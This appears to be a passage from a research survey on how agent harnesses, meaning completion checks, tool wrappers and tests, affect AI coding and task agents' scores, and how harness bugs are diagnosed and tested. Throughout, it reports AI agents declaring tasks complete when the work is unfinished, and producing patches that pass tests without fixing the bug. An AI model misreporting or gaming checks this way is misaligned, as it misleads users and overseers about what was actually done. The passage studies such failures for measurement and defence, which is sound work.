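Most checks make mistakes in both directions. Suppose 60% of an agent's claims of completion are true, and a check passes 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. For every 100 claims, the results are:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Unfinished work | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Of the 66 accepted claims, 12 are false, so 18% of accepted work is unfinished. Without a check, the figure would be 40%. In general, if a share *t* of claims is true and the check passes a share *a* of true claims and *b* of false ones, the unfinished share of accepted work is

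(1 − *t*)*b* / (*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*).

Halving *b*, the rate at which the check accepts unfinished work, to 15% would cut the unfinished share of accepted work from 18% to 10%. Raising *a*, the rate at which it accepts finished work, to 100% would cut that share only to 17%, though it would save the agent from redoing finished work.

The check in the table stops 28 false claims and wrongly rejects six true ones. Ignoring the cost of running it, the check is worthwhile unless rejecting a finished task does more than 28 / 6, or about 4.7, times as much harm as accepting an unfinished one. The check is harder to justify when the agent is more reliable. If 95% of the agent's claims are true, the same check stops 3.5 false claims per 100 and wrongly rejects 9.5 true ones, so it is worthwhile only if accepting an unfinished task does at least 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a finished one.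 This may help explain why Anthropic's evaluator became an unnecessary expense on easier work.

Rejections also cost time, and they can start a loop. Suppose an agent keeps resubmitting the same work, and the check makes a fresh and independent judgement each time. After three attempts, 99.9% of the finished work has passed, but so has 66% of the unfinished work. The unfinished share of accepted work rises from 18% to 30%. A judge based on a language model has some of this weakness, because its verdict can vary from one attempt to the next. A deterministic check does not, but if it wrongly rejects finished work, resubmitting that work will never help. The agent may then spend its remaining budget changing something that was already right. (All of these rates are illustrations.)

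A harness therefore needs a limit on further attempts. At that limit, it can end the run as unfinished and give the user the reasons for the last rejection, or it can accept the work. The harness that Shah and Kathrotia tested accepts changes made on the last permitted turn. When they moved it to a stronger model, one of the 20 runs ended with an untested change because of this exception.

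## How can a harness fault be told from a model fault?

The direct test is to rerun the same model with a sound harness. But nobody can be certain that a harness is sound, so researchers compare existing harnesses or study records of failed runs. They use three main methods.

| Method | What researchers do | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed comparison | Run several models in several harnesses on the same tasks | How much scores depend on the model, the harness and the pairing | Which part of a harness makes the difference |
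| Trace diagnosis | Follow a failed run back to the code behind each step | The step and the code that probably caused the failure | Whether a better model would have avoided it |
| Version comparison | Run one model in successive releases of one harness | The release in which performance changed | Whether other models would be affected in the same way |

### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose two models attempt the same tasks in two harnesses, with these scores. (The numbers are an illustration.)

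| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 62 | 56 |
| Model B | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| Average | 60 | 68 | 64 |

The score of model *m* in harness *h* is the sum of four parts:

score(*m*, *h*) = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction.

The overall mean is 64. Model A averages 56, so its effect is −8. Harness 1 averages 60, so its effect is −4. Adding both effects to the mean gives a predicted score of 52 for model A in harness 1. The actual score is 50, so the interaction is −2.

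Harness 2 adds 12 points for model A and 4 for model B. The average gain of 8 points is wrong for both, so the interaction between harness and model matters to anyone choosing a harness for a particular model.

Scores also change from one run to the next. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares agents on medical tasks, adds a fifth part for this variation. A study that runs each combination of model and harness only once can't separate chance from interaction, so a lucky run may look like a good match between the two.

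A harness effect doesn't necessarily indicate a harness defect. Harness 2 may score higher because it offers extra help, and it may have defects of its own. Repairing a defect may also produce no harness effect, because most benchmarks give no credit for an honest report of failure. A repair that turned every false success into an honest failure would benefit users greatly but leave scores on those benchmarks unchanged.

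### Seven harnesses and ten models

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) paired seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general tasks, such as correcting business records or repairing software. It also tested seven of the models on 26 tasks that involve images or other non-text material. This made 20,454 runs, one for each combination of task, model and harness. Each task has three to seven parts, and ordinary code checks the finished files. An agent gets partial credit for the parts it completes, but scores zero if it breaks a safety rule.

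On the general tasks, nine of the ten models had a gap of 5.0 to 9.5 points between their best and worst harness. Some of this gap is due to chance. Yao and colleagues give 95% intervals for the difference between two harnesses in two cases, and each is about 3.5 points either way. If other pairs vary as much, seven equally good harnesses would still differ by about 3 points from best to worst.

Luck can't explain the results of the tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in the Goose harness. Qwen averaged 52.8 over all harnesses, the models averaged 62.5 in Goose, and the overall mean was about 65.0. Without an interaction between model and harness, Qwen would have scored about 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0 = 50.3 in Goose, so the interaction is about −24 points.

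No harness was best for every model. Yao and colleagues chose a harness for each model on some tasks and tested the choice on others. Compared with using a single shared harness, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points but left the average score within 0.14 points, so many of the smaller differences in average score didn't carry over to new tasks.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna label errors in a sample of runs. The table covers 5,600 runs on general tasks. Three quarters of them received less than full credit, so its figures are not failure rates for ordinary runs.

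| Type of error | Runs with the error | Errors from which the agent fully recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A check or claim of completion conflicts with the evidence or omits a requirement | 948 | 7 of 962 |
| The agent calls an unsuitable tool or gives it a bad argument | 694 | 655 of 729 |
| A decision conflicts with a rule or fact the agent already has | 596 | 94 of 614 |
| Files or records are missing, inconsistent or duplicated | 399 | 26 of 401 |
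| The agent repeats an invalid action or makes a faulty repair | 262 | 160 of 263 |
| The agent keeps investigating or deciding without acting | 55 | 2 of 55 |

Agents usually recovered from bad tool calls, which produce visible feedback, but almost never from faulty checks. In the fault-injection tests, agents likewise noticed error messages much more often than wrong values.

The labels also help locate harness faults. Missing or inconsistent files appeared in 197 of 800 sampled runs with the Nanobot harness, compared with 26 to 41 for each of the others. Every harness's sample contained the same ten models in equal numbers, so the models alone can't account for the gap. One possible cause is that Nanobot sometimes replaced a tool result with a compaction notice before the model had seen the result. This happened in 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

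Yao and colleagues released the first version of the benchmark in May 2026, with 106 tasks, six harnesses, eight models and 5,194 runs. They describe many of the failures as "execution-alignment failures", in which the model's reasoning is plausible but no longer matches the tool output, the files or the required result. They caution that the scores compare whole configurations and do not isolate the effect of any one mechanism.

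### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often affects scores more than the choice between models of similar strength. They ran three such models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one compressed the context and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. The scores are percentages, averaged over two runs.

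| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5.0 points. The average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance across models.

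That ratio depends heavily on what Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared. They picked models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and built harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. They do not claim that the ratio holds elsewhere, and they acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of how different two harnesses are.

The same decomposition gives quite different results for Harness-Bench. The shares below are calculated from the average scores in each study. The interaction column also contains chance variation.

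| Comparison | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, three similar models | 3% | 88% | 10% |
| Yao and colleagues, eight highest-scoring models | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Yao and colleagues, all ten models | 51% | 11% | 38% |

Adding two weaker models raised the model's share of performance from 31% to 51%. A claim that the harness accounts for some percentage of performance therefore means little without a list of the models and harnesses tested.

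Studies of Terminal-Bench 2.0 also suggest a more even balance between model and harness. *How good is your harness?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a statistical method to separate the effects of models and harnesses on agents' scores. It finds that choosing the best harness improves scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. Guo and colleagues examined public submissions to the same benchmark and concluded that the harness alone could not explain the results, because agents still need a model that is good at planning, coding and debugging.

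*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gave a coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real software bugs. The choice between a stronger and a weaker model explained about half of the variation in results. The type of feedback the agent received between rounds, which is part of the harness, had no detectable effect.

A difference between harnesses can also reflect speed. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that switching from Codex to the Terminus-2 harness, with the same OpenAI model, lowered accuracy on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench by up to 29.9 points. A larger time budget for each task closed the gap. Someone who saw only the drop in accuracy might look for a defect in how Terminus-2 handles tools or context, when the agent mainly needed more time.

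### Should every published score name its harness?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every published agent score come with a "harness card" that lists settings such as the tools, step limits, rules for compaction and retries, and checks on the final answer. Studies that compare models should either test them all in one stated harness or test at least two models in at least two harnesses.

On one cited benchmark of harder software tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. If a competitor's score were reported as 50% with no harness named, a reader couldn't tell whether the competitor was better or worse than Opus.

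A score presented as evidence about a model has to be separable from the harness. One objection is that this separation is artificial because people use models and harnesses together. That is reasonable for a company choosing between two finished agents, which needs only the combined score, but if the company plans to build its own harness, it will also want to know which harness was used.

Another objection is that a standard harness would make disclosure unnecessary. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept standard harnesses for comparing models, but argue that any such harness suits some models better than others. In their tests, GLM-5.1 beat Kimi K2.6 by five points in the full harness but lost by 2.5 in the improved one. They count six such reversals out of nine possible, although three depend on half-point gaps, each equal to one extra success in 200 attempts.

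The case for disclosure requires only that a harness can change a score enough to affect a comparison, so it doesn't depend on the 7.8 ratio. Every crossed study here except the feedback experiment gives some evidence that a harness can do this. Naming the harness may still not be enough to make a result reproducible, which is a harder problem. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which optimizes harness code automatically, could not use the agent ForgeCode's public code to reproduce the 81.8% its developers had reported on Terminal-Bench 2.0, apparently because the score depended on parts they had not published.

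### From a failed run to the code behind it

A crossed comparison can show that a harness performs badly, but an engineer still has to find the defect. HarnessFix, a repair system by Chen, Wang and colleagues, works back from the trajectory of a failed run to the harness code. The AppWorld payment run is one example.

| Step | What happened | What HarnessFix records |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The agent read the instructions for a payment request, which listed the recipient's email address as a required field | The agent obtained information |
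| 4 | It sent a request with an amount and a description but no email address; the harness caught the error | The status is "success", but nothing changed in the app |
| 5 | The harness returned "success" | Again, nothing changed in the app |
| 6 | The completion guard accepted that status, and the agent declared the task complete | The agent ended the run |

A language model records each step's purpose, its reported status and any changes to files or data. Recording the status separately from the changes exposes the problem here, because the status alone looks fine.

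HarnessFix then adds two kinds of link. A data link between steps 3 and 4 shows that the email requirement was available to the agent but missing from its request. A control link between steps 5 and 6 shows that the harness let the run end because it had received "success". Other records connect these links to the prompt files and code that produced them.

A second model traces the links back from the failed result to find the steps responsible. It attributes the AppWorld failure to three layers of the harness: observability, because the error disappeared; lifecycle, because the run ended too soon; and verification, because the guard did not require evidence of a payment request. HarnessFix combines similar diagnoses from several runs before it changes anything, because a single failure could be an accident.

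It also limits what a repair may change. The permitted types of repair come from the study of 30 open-source agents. In the AppWorld case, the system could edit the agent's core code and the code that records results, but not the task data, the test labels or the public interfaces.

A repair may also break something that used to work, so HarnessFix tests each repair on separate validation tasks. It keeps the repair only if the target problem becomes less common and the number of newly failed tasks stays within a limit.

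Regression checks matter for edits to skills too. *SAGE* (2026) compared a simple rule for accepting skill edits with a stricter statistical one, using four models and five benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V4 on a mathematics benchmark, edits accepted under the simple rule broke 36.5% of the tasks the agent could already solve. The stricter rule reduced this to zero. SAGE's final skills also performed better, whereas rejecting every edit would have prevented regressions without improving the skills.

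### What the repairs achieved

Chen and colleagues tested HarnessFix on SWE-bench Verified, AppWorld, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GAIA, a set of research questions. They ran GPT-5 mini three times on test tasks not used for repairs. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with each setup, including versions of HarnessFix with one feature removed.

| Harness | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
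|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.3 | 45.3 | 36.7 | 17.6 |
| Full HarnessFix | 61.7 | 57.3 | 43.0 | 26.5 |
| Changes to prompts only | 50.6 | 48.3 | 37.4 | 18.6 |
| No diagnosis from traces | 51.1 | 50.7 | 38.1 | 21.6 |
| No limits on the type of edit | 50.6 | 49.3 | 37.4 | 18.6 |
| No regression check | 55.6 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 24.5 |

The full system gained between 6.3 and 18.4 percentage points. The smaller gains are based on few tasks. Terminal-Bench had 34 test tasks, so an improvement of 8.9 points means about three more tasks solved per run.

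Changing only the prompts raised scores by one point or less on AppWorld and Terminal-Bench. This makes sense for a fault such as the swallowed payment error, because no instruction can make the model read a message it never receives. Unlimited editing, which also allowed code changes, did no better on those two benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a harness repaired from GPT-5 mini's failures would help other models on GAIA. For comparison, the last column gives the results from using HarnessFix with each model itself.

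| Model | Original harness | Harness repaired with GPT-5 mini | Harness repaired with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.9 | 66.7 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 63.3 | 72.8 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.4 | 78.3 | 83.9 |

All four models improved with the borrowed repairs, which is good evidence that some of the flaws were in the harness and not peculiar to GPT-5 mini. But the borrowed repairs brought each model only 31% to 61% of the gain it got from repairs made with that model. The rest of the gain probably came from changes that suited one model's behavior, and so depended on both the harness and the model.

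The diagnoses themselves are less conclusive. Three people labelled 80 failed runs, and HarnessFix identified the same responsible step in 85.0% of them and the same piece of code or prompt in 81.3%. With only the raw trajectory, it matched their labels in 55.0% and 50.0% of runs, respectively. The links help, but the researchers had already attributed all 80 failures to the harness, and every diagnosis names at least one harness layer. The test therefore measures whether HarnessFix can locate the fault in a faulty harness, not whether it can recognise a sound harness with a weak model.

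The validation tasks, which played no part in the diagnosis, provide better evidence on that question. If the same model does better on them after a narrow repair to the harness, the original harness was probably limiting its performance.

### One model in 35 releases

Users often complain that a coding agent has become worse, and they usually blame the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness may have changed instead. Over the period studied, Codex averaged 12.4 releases a week and OpenCode 18.0, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. Some harnesses also update without the user's approval.

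To isolate the harness, the researchers tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B. They ran the model on their own server so that no supplier could update it unnoticed. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a ten-minute limit per task, for a total of 3,500 runs.

The later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, and some early ones did better than their successors. The later ones also used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls, so users could be right that the agent had become slower and more expensive even though the model was the same.

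Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that changes to context management and to the code that communicates with the model most often accompanied a decline in results. Releases with more new features tended to solve more tasks, at a higher cost (a correlation of 0.438). The researchers examined 22 aspects of the development process, so these links are better treated as places to investigate than as established causes. The project's automated checks did not catch any of the specific declines they document.

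The harness may have improved even though the test found no significant improvement. Each release had only 100 attempts. If, for example, two releases each had a true solve rate of 40% and all attempts were independent, their scores would differ by more than 7 points about a third of the time. The real variation is probably smaller because all releases attempted the same tasks. The ten-minute limit may also have penalised later releases if their extra tool calls took longer. And a later release may work better with newer models, which a test with one fixed model can't detect.

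### Failures that resist a single explanation

An interaction between model and harness can make it unclear which is at fault, as with Qwen's poor results in Goose. In 261 inspected runs, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, 68 of them to "read" or "read_file". Qwen made no such mistakes in OpenCode, which has a "read" tool. Goose is designed for models to read text files through the command line, and other models did so.

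Both the harness and the model are at fault for Qwen's bad calls in Goose, because a change to either one could have prevented them. Goose could accept "read" as another name for the command it already offers, and Qwen could have used the tools on the list it was given. Qwen did much better in OpenCode, which suggests a fault in Goose, while GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 71.5 in Goose suggests a fault in Qwen.

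This mismatch is only part of the explanation, since the bad calls affected just 33 tasks. Qwen's median run in Goose made five requests to the model, compared with 10 to 18 in the other harnesses, and in some Goose runs it worked out the right decisions but never wrote the files. A trace shows where the model stopped but may not show why.

Even when an engineer changes only one thing, random variation can make a useless edit look like a repair. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 60% of the time, whatever the harness. If an engineer sees it fail, edits the harness and runs the task again, the second run will still succeed 60% of the time. If the engineer ran the task ten times with each version, a real improvement from 60% to, say, 90% would usually produce about three more successes, but a gap that large would also appear fairly often by chance. Repeated runs across many tasks are therefore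 more useful than one successful rerun.

Diagnoses made by language models add another uncertainty. In the study by Yao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna's labels matched those of each of two human annotators on at least 97 of 100 runs, but many runs had no confirmed error, which makes agreement easier. Of all 6,864 labelled runs, 1,467 lacked enough evidence for any classification. The labels also describe what went wrong, such as an inadequate check, but do not establish whether the model should have checked more carefully or the harness should have required it to.

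Some apparent failures come from faults in the scorer or the tasks, not from the model or its harness. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* tested its scoring software on known-correct fixes before running its agent, and 23 of 50 tasks failed. It found five separate causes, all in the scorer, and each would have counted against the model. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking.

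## Can tests find harness bugs before users do?

Crossed comparisons and trace diagnosis start from a poor score or a failed run, but developers would rather find defects before release. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional tests in 137. Most of these tests cover ordinary functions such as parsers, settings and storage, and few cover failures that unfold over several tool calls. The study recorded whether each project had tests, but not whether the tests worked.

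### Why ordinary tests fit harnesses badly

An ordinary test runs code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. A harness gets much of its input from a model, which may reply differently each time, so developers usually replace the model with a mock that returns a prepared reply. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines mocks with recorded traces and automatic checks on those traces. It reports faster diagnosis and higher test coverage in case studies, but gives no measured comparison.

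A mock is useful only if it behaves like what it replaces. If a real tool call always carries an ID and the mocked one doesn't, the test may fail for a reason that could never occur in practice, or stop before it reaches the code it was meant to check. If a mocked payments server never returns an error, the test can't show how the wrapper handles one.

Language models now write many of these mocks, and a passing test is weak evidence that the mocks are right. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed the mocks from 165 test suites in general Java and Python projects and asked models and coding agents to write the missing ones. With mini-SWE-agent, about 96% of the Python test cases passed, but the simulated replies matched the reference versions with an F1 of only 49%. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, since more than one mock can be reasonable. The researchers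 had also removed the code of the real dependencies, so the models had to work without it.

Silent failures cause a different problem, because someone has to decide what result a test should expect. The programmer in the refund example wanted the wrapper to turn errors into an empty "success". A test written by the same programmer would probably expect that too, so it would pass with the defect in place and fail if someone later fixed it.

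Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch. In March 2026, the company changed Claude Code to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the code cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug caused no crashes and appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, which a short automated test is unlikely to create. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from staff. Users reported forgetfulness and repetition, and Anthropic fixed the bug 15 days after releasing the change.

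### What existing tests cover

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the developers' own tests for ten popular open-source agents. It focused on model-dependent harness code, meaning any statement that uses a value from the model's reply or runs only because of such a value, even if the value has passed through other code first. In the refund agent, this would include the code that reads a tool call but not the code that loads a password.

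On average, the tests ran 44% of the model-dependent lines and 41% of the branches, which are the paths a program can take at each decision. For the projects as a whole, the figures were 49% and 37%. Coverage was low throughout the projects, not just in the model-dependent code.

A test can run a line without being able to detect a fault in it. Mutation testing measures this second ability. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests detect a fault if they pass on the original and at least one fails on the altered copy. Then

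mutation score = faults detected / faults planted.

Suppose a sound refund wrapper returns an error to the model whenever the server's status code is 400 or above. One altered copy does so only above 400, and another returns "success" instead of the error. (The example is an illustration.)

| Test | Copy with "above 400" | Copy that returns "success" | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server replies 200; expect success | Not detected | Not detected | 0 of 2 |
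| Server replies 410; expect an error | Not detected | Detected | 1 of 2 |
| Server replies 400; expect an error | Detected | Detected | 2 of 2 |

All three tests run the line that checks the status code, so a coverage report would give each of them credit for it.

The ten agents had an average mutation score of 33.6% on their model-dependent code, ranging from 3.6% for RD-Agent to 70.9% for Kimi Code. About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran. For another 26%, tests ran the altered code and still passed, so higher coverage alone wouldn't have exposed those faults.

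Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decision points in this code. Tests exercised every outcome for 38% of the decisions about tool calls, but only 18% each for decisions about processing tool results and recovering from errors. A harness is most likely to conceal an error in code from these last two groups. Tool calls have a fixed format that a programmer can copy into a test, but recovery code often depends on what happened several steps earlier.

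Kimi Code seems to do better because its developers wrote reusable helpers that produce correctly formatted model replies, realistic sequences of calls and small local servers. OpenClaw, which scored 53.2%, also uses many mocks but builds them case by case.

### HarnessTester and the 250 old bugs

HarnessTester, which Xiong and colleagues built, tries to supply the same kind of support automatically:

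1. It finds model-dependent code that the existing tests don't reach.
2. It asks a language model to write a test for that code. The instructions require simulated replies in the real format, a realistic history of earlier steps, and behaviour that other tests haven't already exercised.
3. The model can look up the definition of any class or function it needs, for example to see which fields a tool call must contain.
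4. HarnessTester runs the test, and the model revises it.

With GPT-5 mini and two hours per project, this raised coverage of model-dependent lines by an average of 25.8 percentage points. The gain was about half as large without the format instructions and the lookups.

To see whether the tests could find real bugs, the researchers collected 250 harness bugs that developers had already fixed and that no existing test exposed. They counted a bug as detected if a tool's test failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one, and a person then confirmed that the tool had found the right problem.

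| Method | Bugs found (of 250) | False alarms | Cost per bug found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 | $1.80 |
| HarnessTester without harness-specific support | 15 | 5 | $4.33 |
| Best general test generators | 2 | 0 | $10.84 |

The rise from 15 to 43 is the better measure of what knowledge of the harness adds, because the general generators differ from HarnessTester in many other ways. Some false alarms came from unrealistic mocks. One test left out a required field and then expected behavior from the harness that nobody had promised.

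HarnessTester missed the other 207 bugs, or 83%, although it was given the function or class that contained each one. In ordinary use, it would have to locate the bugs itself, and there would be no fixed version to separate real bugs from false alarms. A clean result from such a tool therefore gives little assurance that a harness is sound. One likely reason for the misses is that a model reading faulty code can mistake what the code does for what it should do. The 83% isn't an estimate of the miss rate for harness bugs in general, since the set excludes bugs that existing tests would catch and bugs that nobody has noticed.

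A low detection rate can still be worth paying for. On recent versions of the agents, HarnessTester's tests led to 122 real bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, for about $82 in model costs plus the time people spent inspecting the failed tests. Developers confirmed 69 of the 77 new bugs that the researchers could report. (Roo Code had closed its issue tracker, which ruled out the other 11.)

One of the new bugs was a silent failure in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The harness saves a history of each run and is supposed to mask passwords and other secrets in it. It masked them in ordinary text and simple lists but not in a list inside another list, so a secret stored there ended up in the saved file while the run looked normal. The test could find the leak because it could check a clear requirement that the secret not appear in the file.

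### Rebuilding bugs from user reports

After a user reports a bug, developers need a way to reproduce it. *AgentBug-Smith* automates this for closed issues that have a fix. It first selects issues whose fix changed harness code, and a manual check found that it classified 92% of a sample correctly. It then builds a container that can run the old version of the agent, with local stand-ins for model providers and other outside services. Finally, a language model reads the report and the fix and writes a test, which must fail on the old version in the way the user described and pass on the fixed one. The test may simulate the model or the network, but never the code that contains the bug. If the test doesn't work, the system revises it and, if necessary, the container.

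From 225 reports, this process reproduced 45 bugs with GPT-4.1 mini, 46 with Kimi K2.5 and 63 with DeepSeek-V3.2. The best existing tool for general software reproduced 31. The three models together reproduced 75 different bugs, and people confirmed 74 of them. The main obstacle was getting the old software to run. With DeepSeek, 128 of the 162 failures came from the environment alone, such as a package that would not install.

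The researchers then assembled a public set of 200 reproducible bugs. Of these, 31.5% involve tool interfaces and 30.5% involve context or memory. The set favours larger repairs, because a fix had to change at least 20 lines to be included.

Coding agents repaired few of these bugs. The best of three, mini-SWE-agent, produced 39 patches that passed the test, but only 18 (9% of all 200 bugs) had the same effect as the developers' fix. OpenHands produced 35 passing patches, of which 17 had the same effect as the fix. A completion check based on the test alone would have accepted roughly one wrong repair for every right one, though reviewers may have rejected some valid alternatives. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

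There is little evidence that agents can use past bugs to repair new ones. The researchers used 121 of the bugs to write a skill that describes common faults without naming any project, then tested mini-SWE-agent on the other 79, which came from different projects. With the skill, it repaired six bugs correctly, up from one without it. In one of the new successes, a harness stored its agent's standing instructions but omitted them from one kind of request to the model. The skill described this type of fault, in which one piece of code fails to pass a value to another, and mini-SWE-agent added the missing value.

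However, the starting figure of one correct patch is inconsistent with the earlier results for all 200 bugs. Without the skill, 28 patches for the 79 bugs passed their tests. Subtracting the results for these bugs from the earlier totals leaves 17 correct patches among the other 121 bugs but only 11 that passed their tests, which is impossible because a correct patch must pass. The two sets of results can't come from the same runs, so some of the apparent improvement may be ordinary variation.

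### Looking for faults in the record of a run

Some faults arise only when the agent is in use, because a service slows down or a message goes to the wrong place. Engineers look for these in telemetry, the record a running system keeps of each step's timing, status, input and output. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do the same. The researchers used five systems of cooperating agents, which write database queries, books, social media posts and web pages, and assess job applicants. Each system ran five tasks without a fault and repeated them with each of ten injected faults, for 275 runs. The researchers removed all traces of the injection from the records and asked five models to rank the likely faults.

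DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with 9% for random guessing. It named both the right fault and the right component in 22% of the runs where the fault had a location. The table counts runs in which the right fault was among a model's first three choices.

| Injected fault | Qwen3-14B (of 25) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
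| A tool returns an error | 25 | 24 |
| A request to another agent times out | 20 | 23 |
| Another agent replies late | 13 | 7 |
| A tool replies late | 9 | 11 |
| An agent repeats the same tool call | 6 | 2 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | 3 | 10 |
| A call goes to the wrong tool | 5 | 3 |
| A tool's output is altered | 5 | 4 |
| An oversized reply enters the context | 1 | 0 |
| A guardrail approves a request it should block | 1 | 1 |

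Three faults picked at random would include the right one in about 7 of 25 runs, so on half of the faults neither model clearly beat chance.

The low scores have different causes. A repeated call shows up in the records as at least three calls with the same name and input, which a few lines of code could count. A late tool reply adds about 15 seconds to a step that is normally short. The models did poorly on these faults because of how they read the records. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not test a simple rule-based detector, which might have done better.

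The guardrail fault is much harder to detect because the record contains a "pass" that looks the same as a legitimate one. An altered tool result can also be well formed, and a misdirected call looks normal to anyone who doesn't know where it should have gone.

A fault-free run of the same task supplies some of the missing knowledge. When Qwen3-14B could compare the records of both runs, it detected oversized replies 55 percentage points more often and late tool replies 35 points more often. It got slightly worse at detecting altered output. It got no better at detecting the guardrail fault, because the guardrail had recorded a "pass" in the fault-free run too. Outside a test, a matching fault-free run may not exist, and somebody would have to establish that it was free of faults.

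### Before release, after a report or during a run

None of these studies sorts its results by error concealment, stale skills and premature completion, so the comparison below is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | When it acts | Error concealment | Stale skills | Premature completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tests | Before release | Yes, if the test simulates an error and expects the model to see it | Rarely, because the outside service is simulated | Yes, if someone has specified which "done" signals the harness must reject |
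| Rebuilt bug reports | After a user notices | Yes, once somebody has found the hidden error | Rarely, because the method looks for fixes to code | Yes, if the user discovers that the work is unfinished |
| Diagnosis from telemetry | During a run or soon after | Yes, if the log keeps the original error | Only if the outdated step causes a visible fault | Poorly, if the only sign is a check that wrongly passed |

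In the refund example, a generated test could make the simulated server return error 410 and check that the model receives it. This would expose the faulty wrapper before any customer lost money. Telemetry would expose it during the first failed refund, if the log included the server's reply as well as the wrapper's "success". Explicit errors were the only faults that the models in the telemetry study recognised almost every time.

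The tests would probably miss the stale refund skill. A programmer who mocks the payments server will give the mock the address that was correct at the time, /v1/refunds, and it will keep answering there after the real server has moved. Rebuilding bug reports can miss stale skills too. AgentBug-Smith's rules class Markdown files as documentation, and skills are usually Markdown files, so a fix that only corrects a skill's text would not qualify. A team that depends on stored skills needs some checks against the live service, such as SkillGuard's contract monitoring.

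When a bug report reveals a defect in the code, developers can add a test that reproduces it to the suite they run before every release, which can prevent the next failure of the same kind. Only 47% of the fixes that AgentBug-Smith started from included a test. It produced working tests for 21 to 29 of the bugs that lacked one, depending on the model.

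## Do better base models reduce these failures?

Base models improve every few months, and a better one might make harness repairs unnecessary. It could need less support, make better use of that support, or recover when the harness fails. The harness could also end up full of code written for an older model's weaknesses. The evidence differs for each effect, and studies define "stronger" differently. Some rank models by a public score, some by their results in a basic harness, and one by size and hosting.

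### Does the harness matter less as models improve?

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with public results for Claude models on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many percentage points each of three harnesses gained over the minimal mini-SWE-agent. The figure in brackets, calculated from the same results, is the share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that the gain removed.

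| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 13.6 (29%) | 5.5 (16%) |
| SWE-agent | 9.6 (20%) | 4.1 (12%) |
| An entry listed as "Tools" | 10.4 (22%) | 7.5 (21%) |

All three harnesses produced smaller gains with the newer model. Two of them lost almost half of their benefit even in the bracketed figures, which adjust for the fact that a model with fewer failures has less to gain.

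Hu and colleagues then ran their own comparison of mini-SWE-agent and the much larger OpenCode on 300 software problems from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode solved 18 more tasks than mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3-Max, but only 8 more with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. Across the five DeepSeek models, OpenCode had a very small lead with DeepSeek-R1, which grew with the intermediate models and fell to two tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest.

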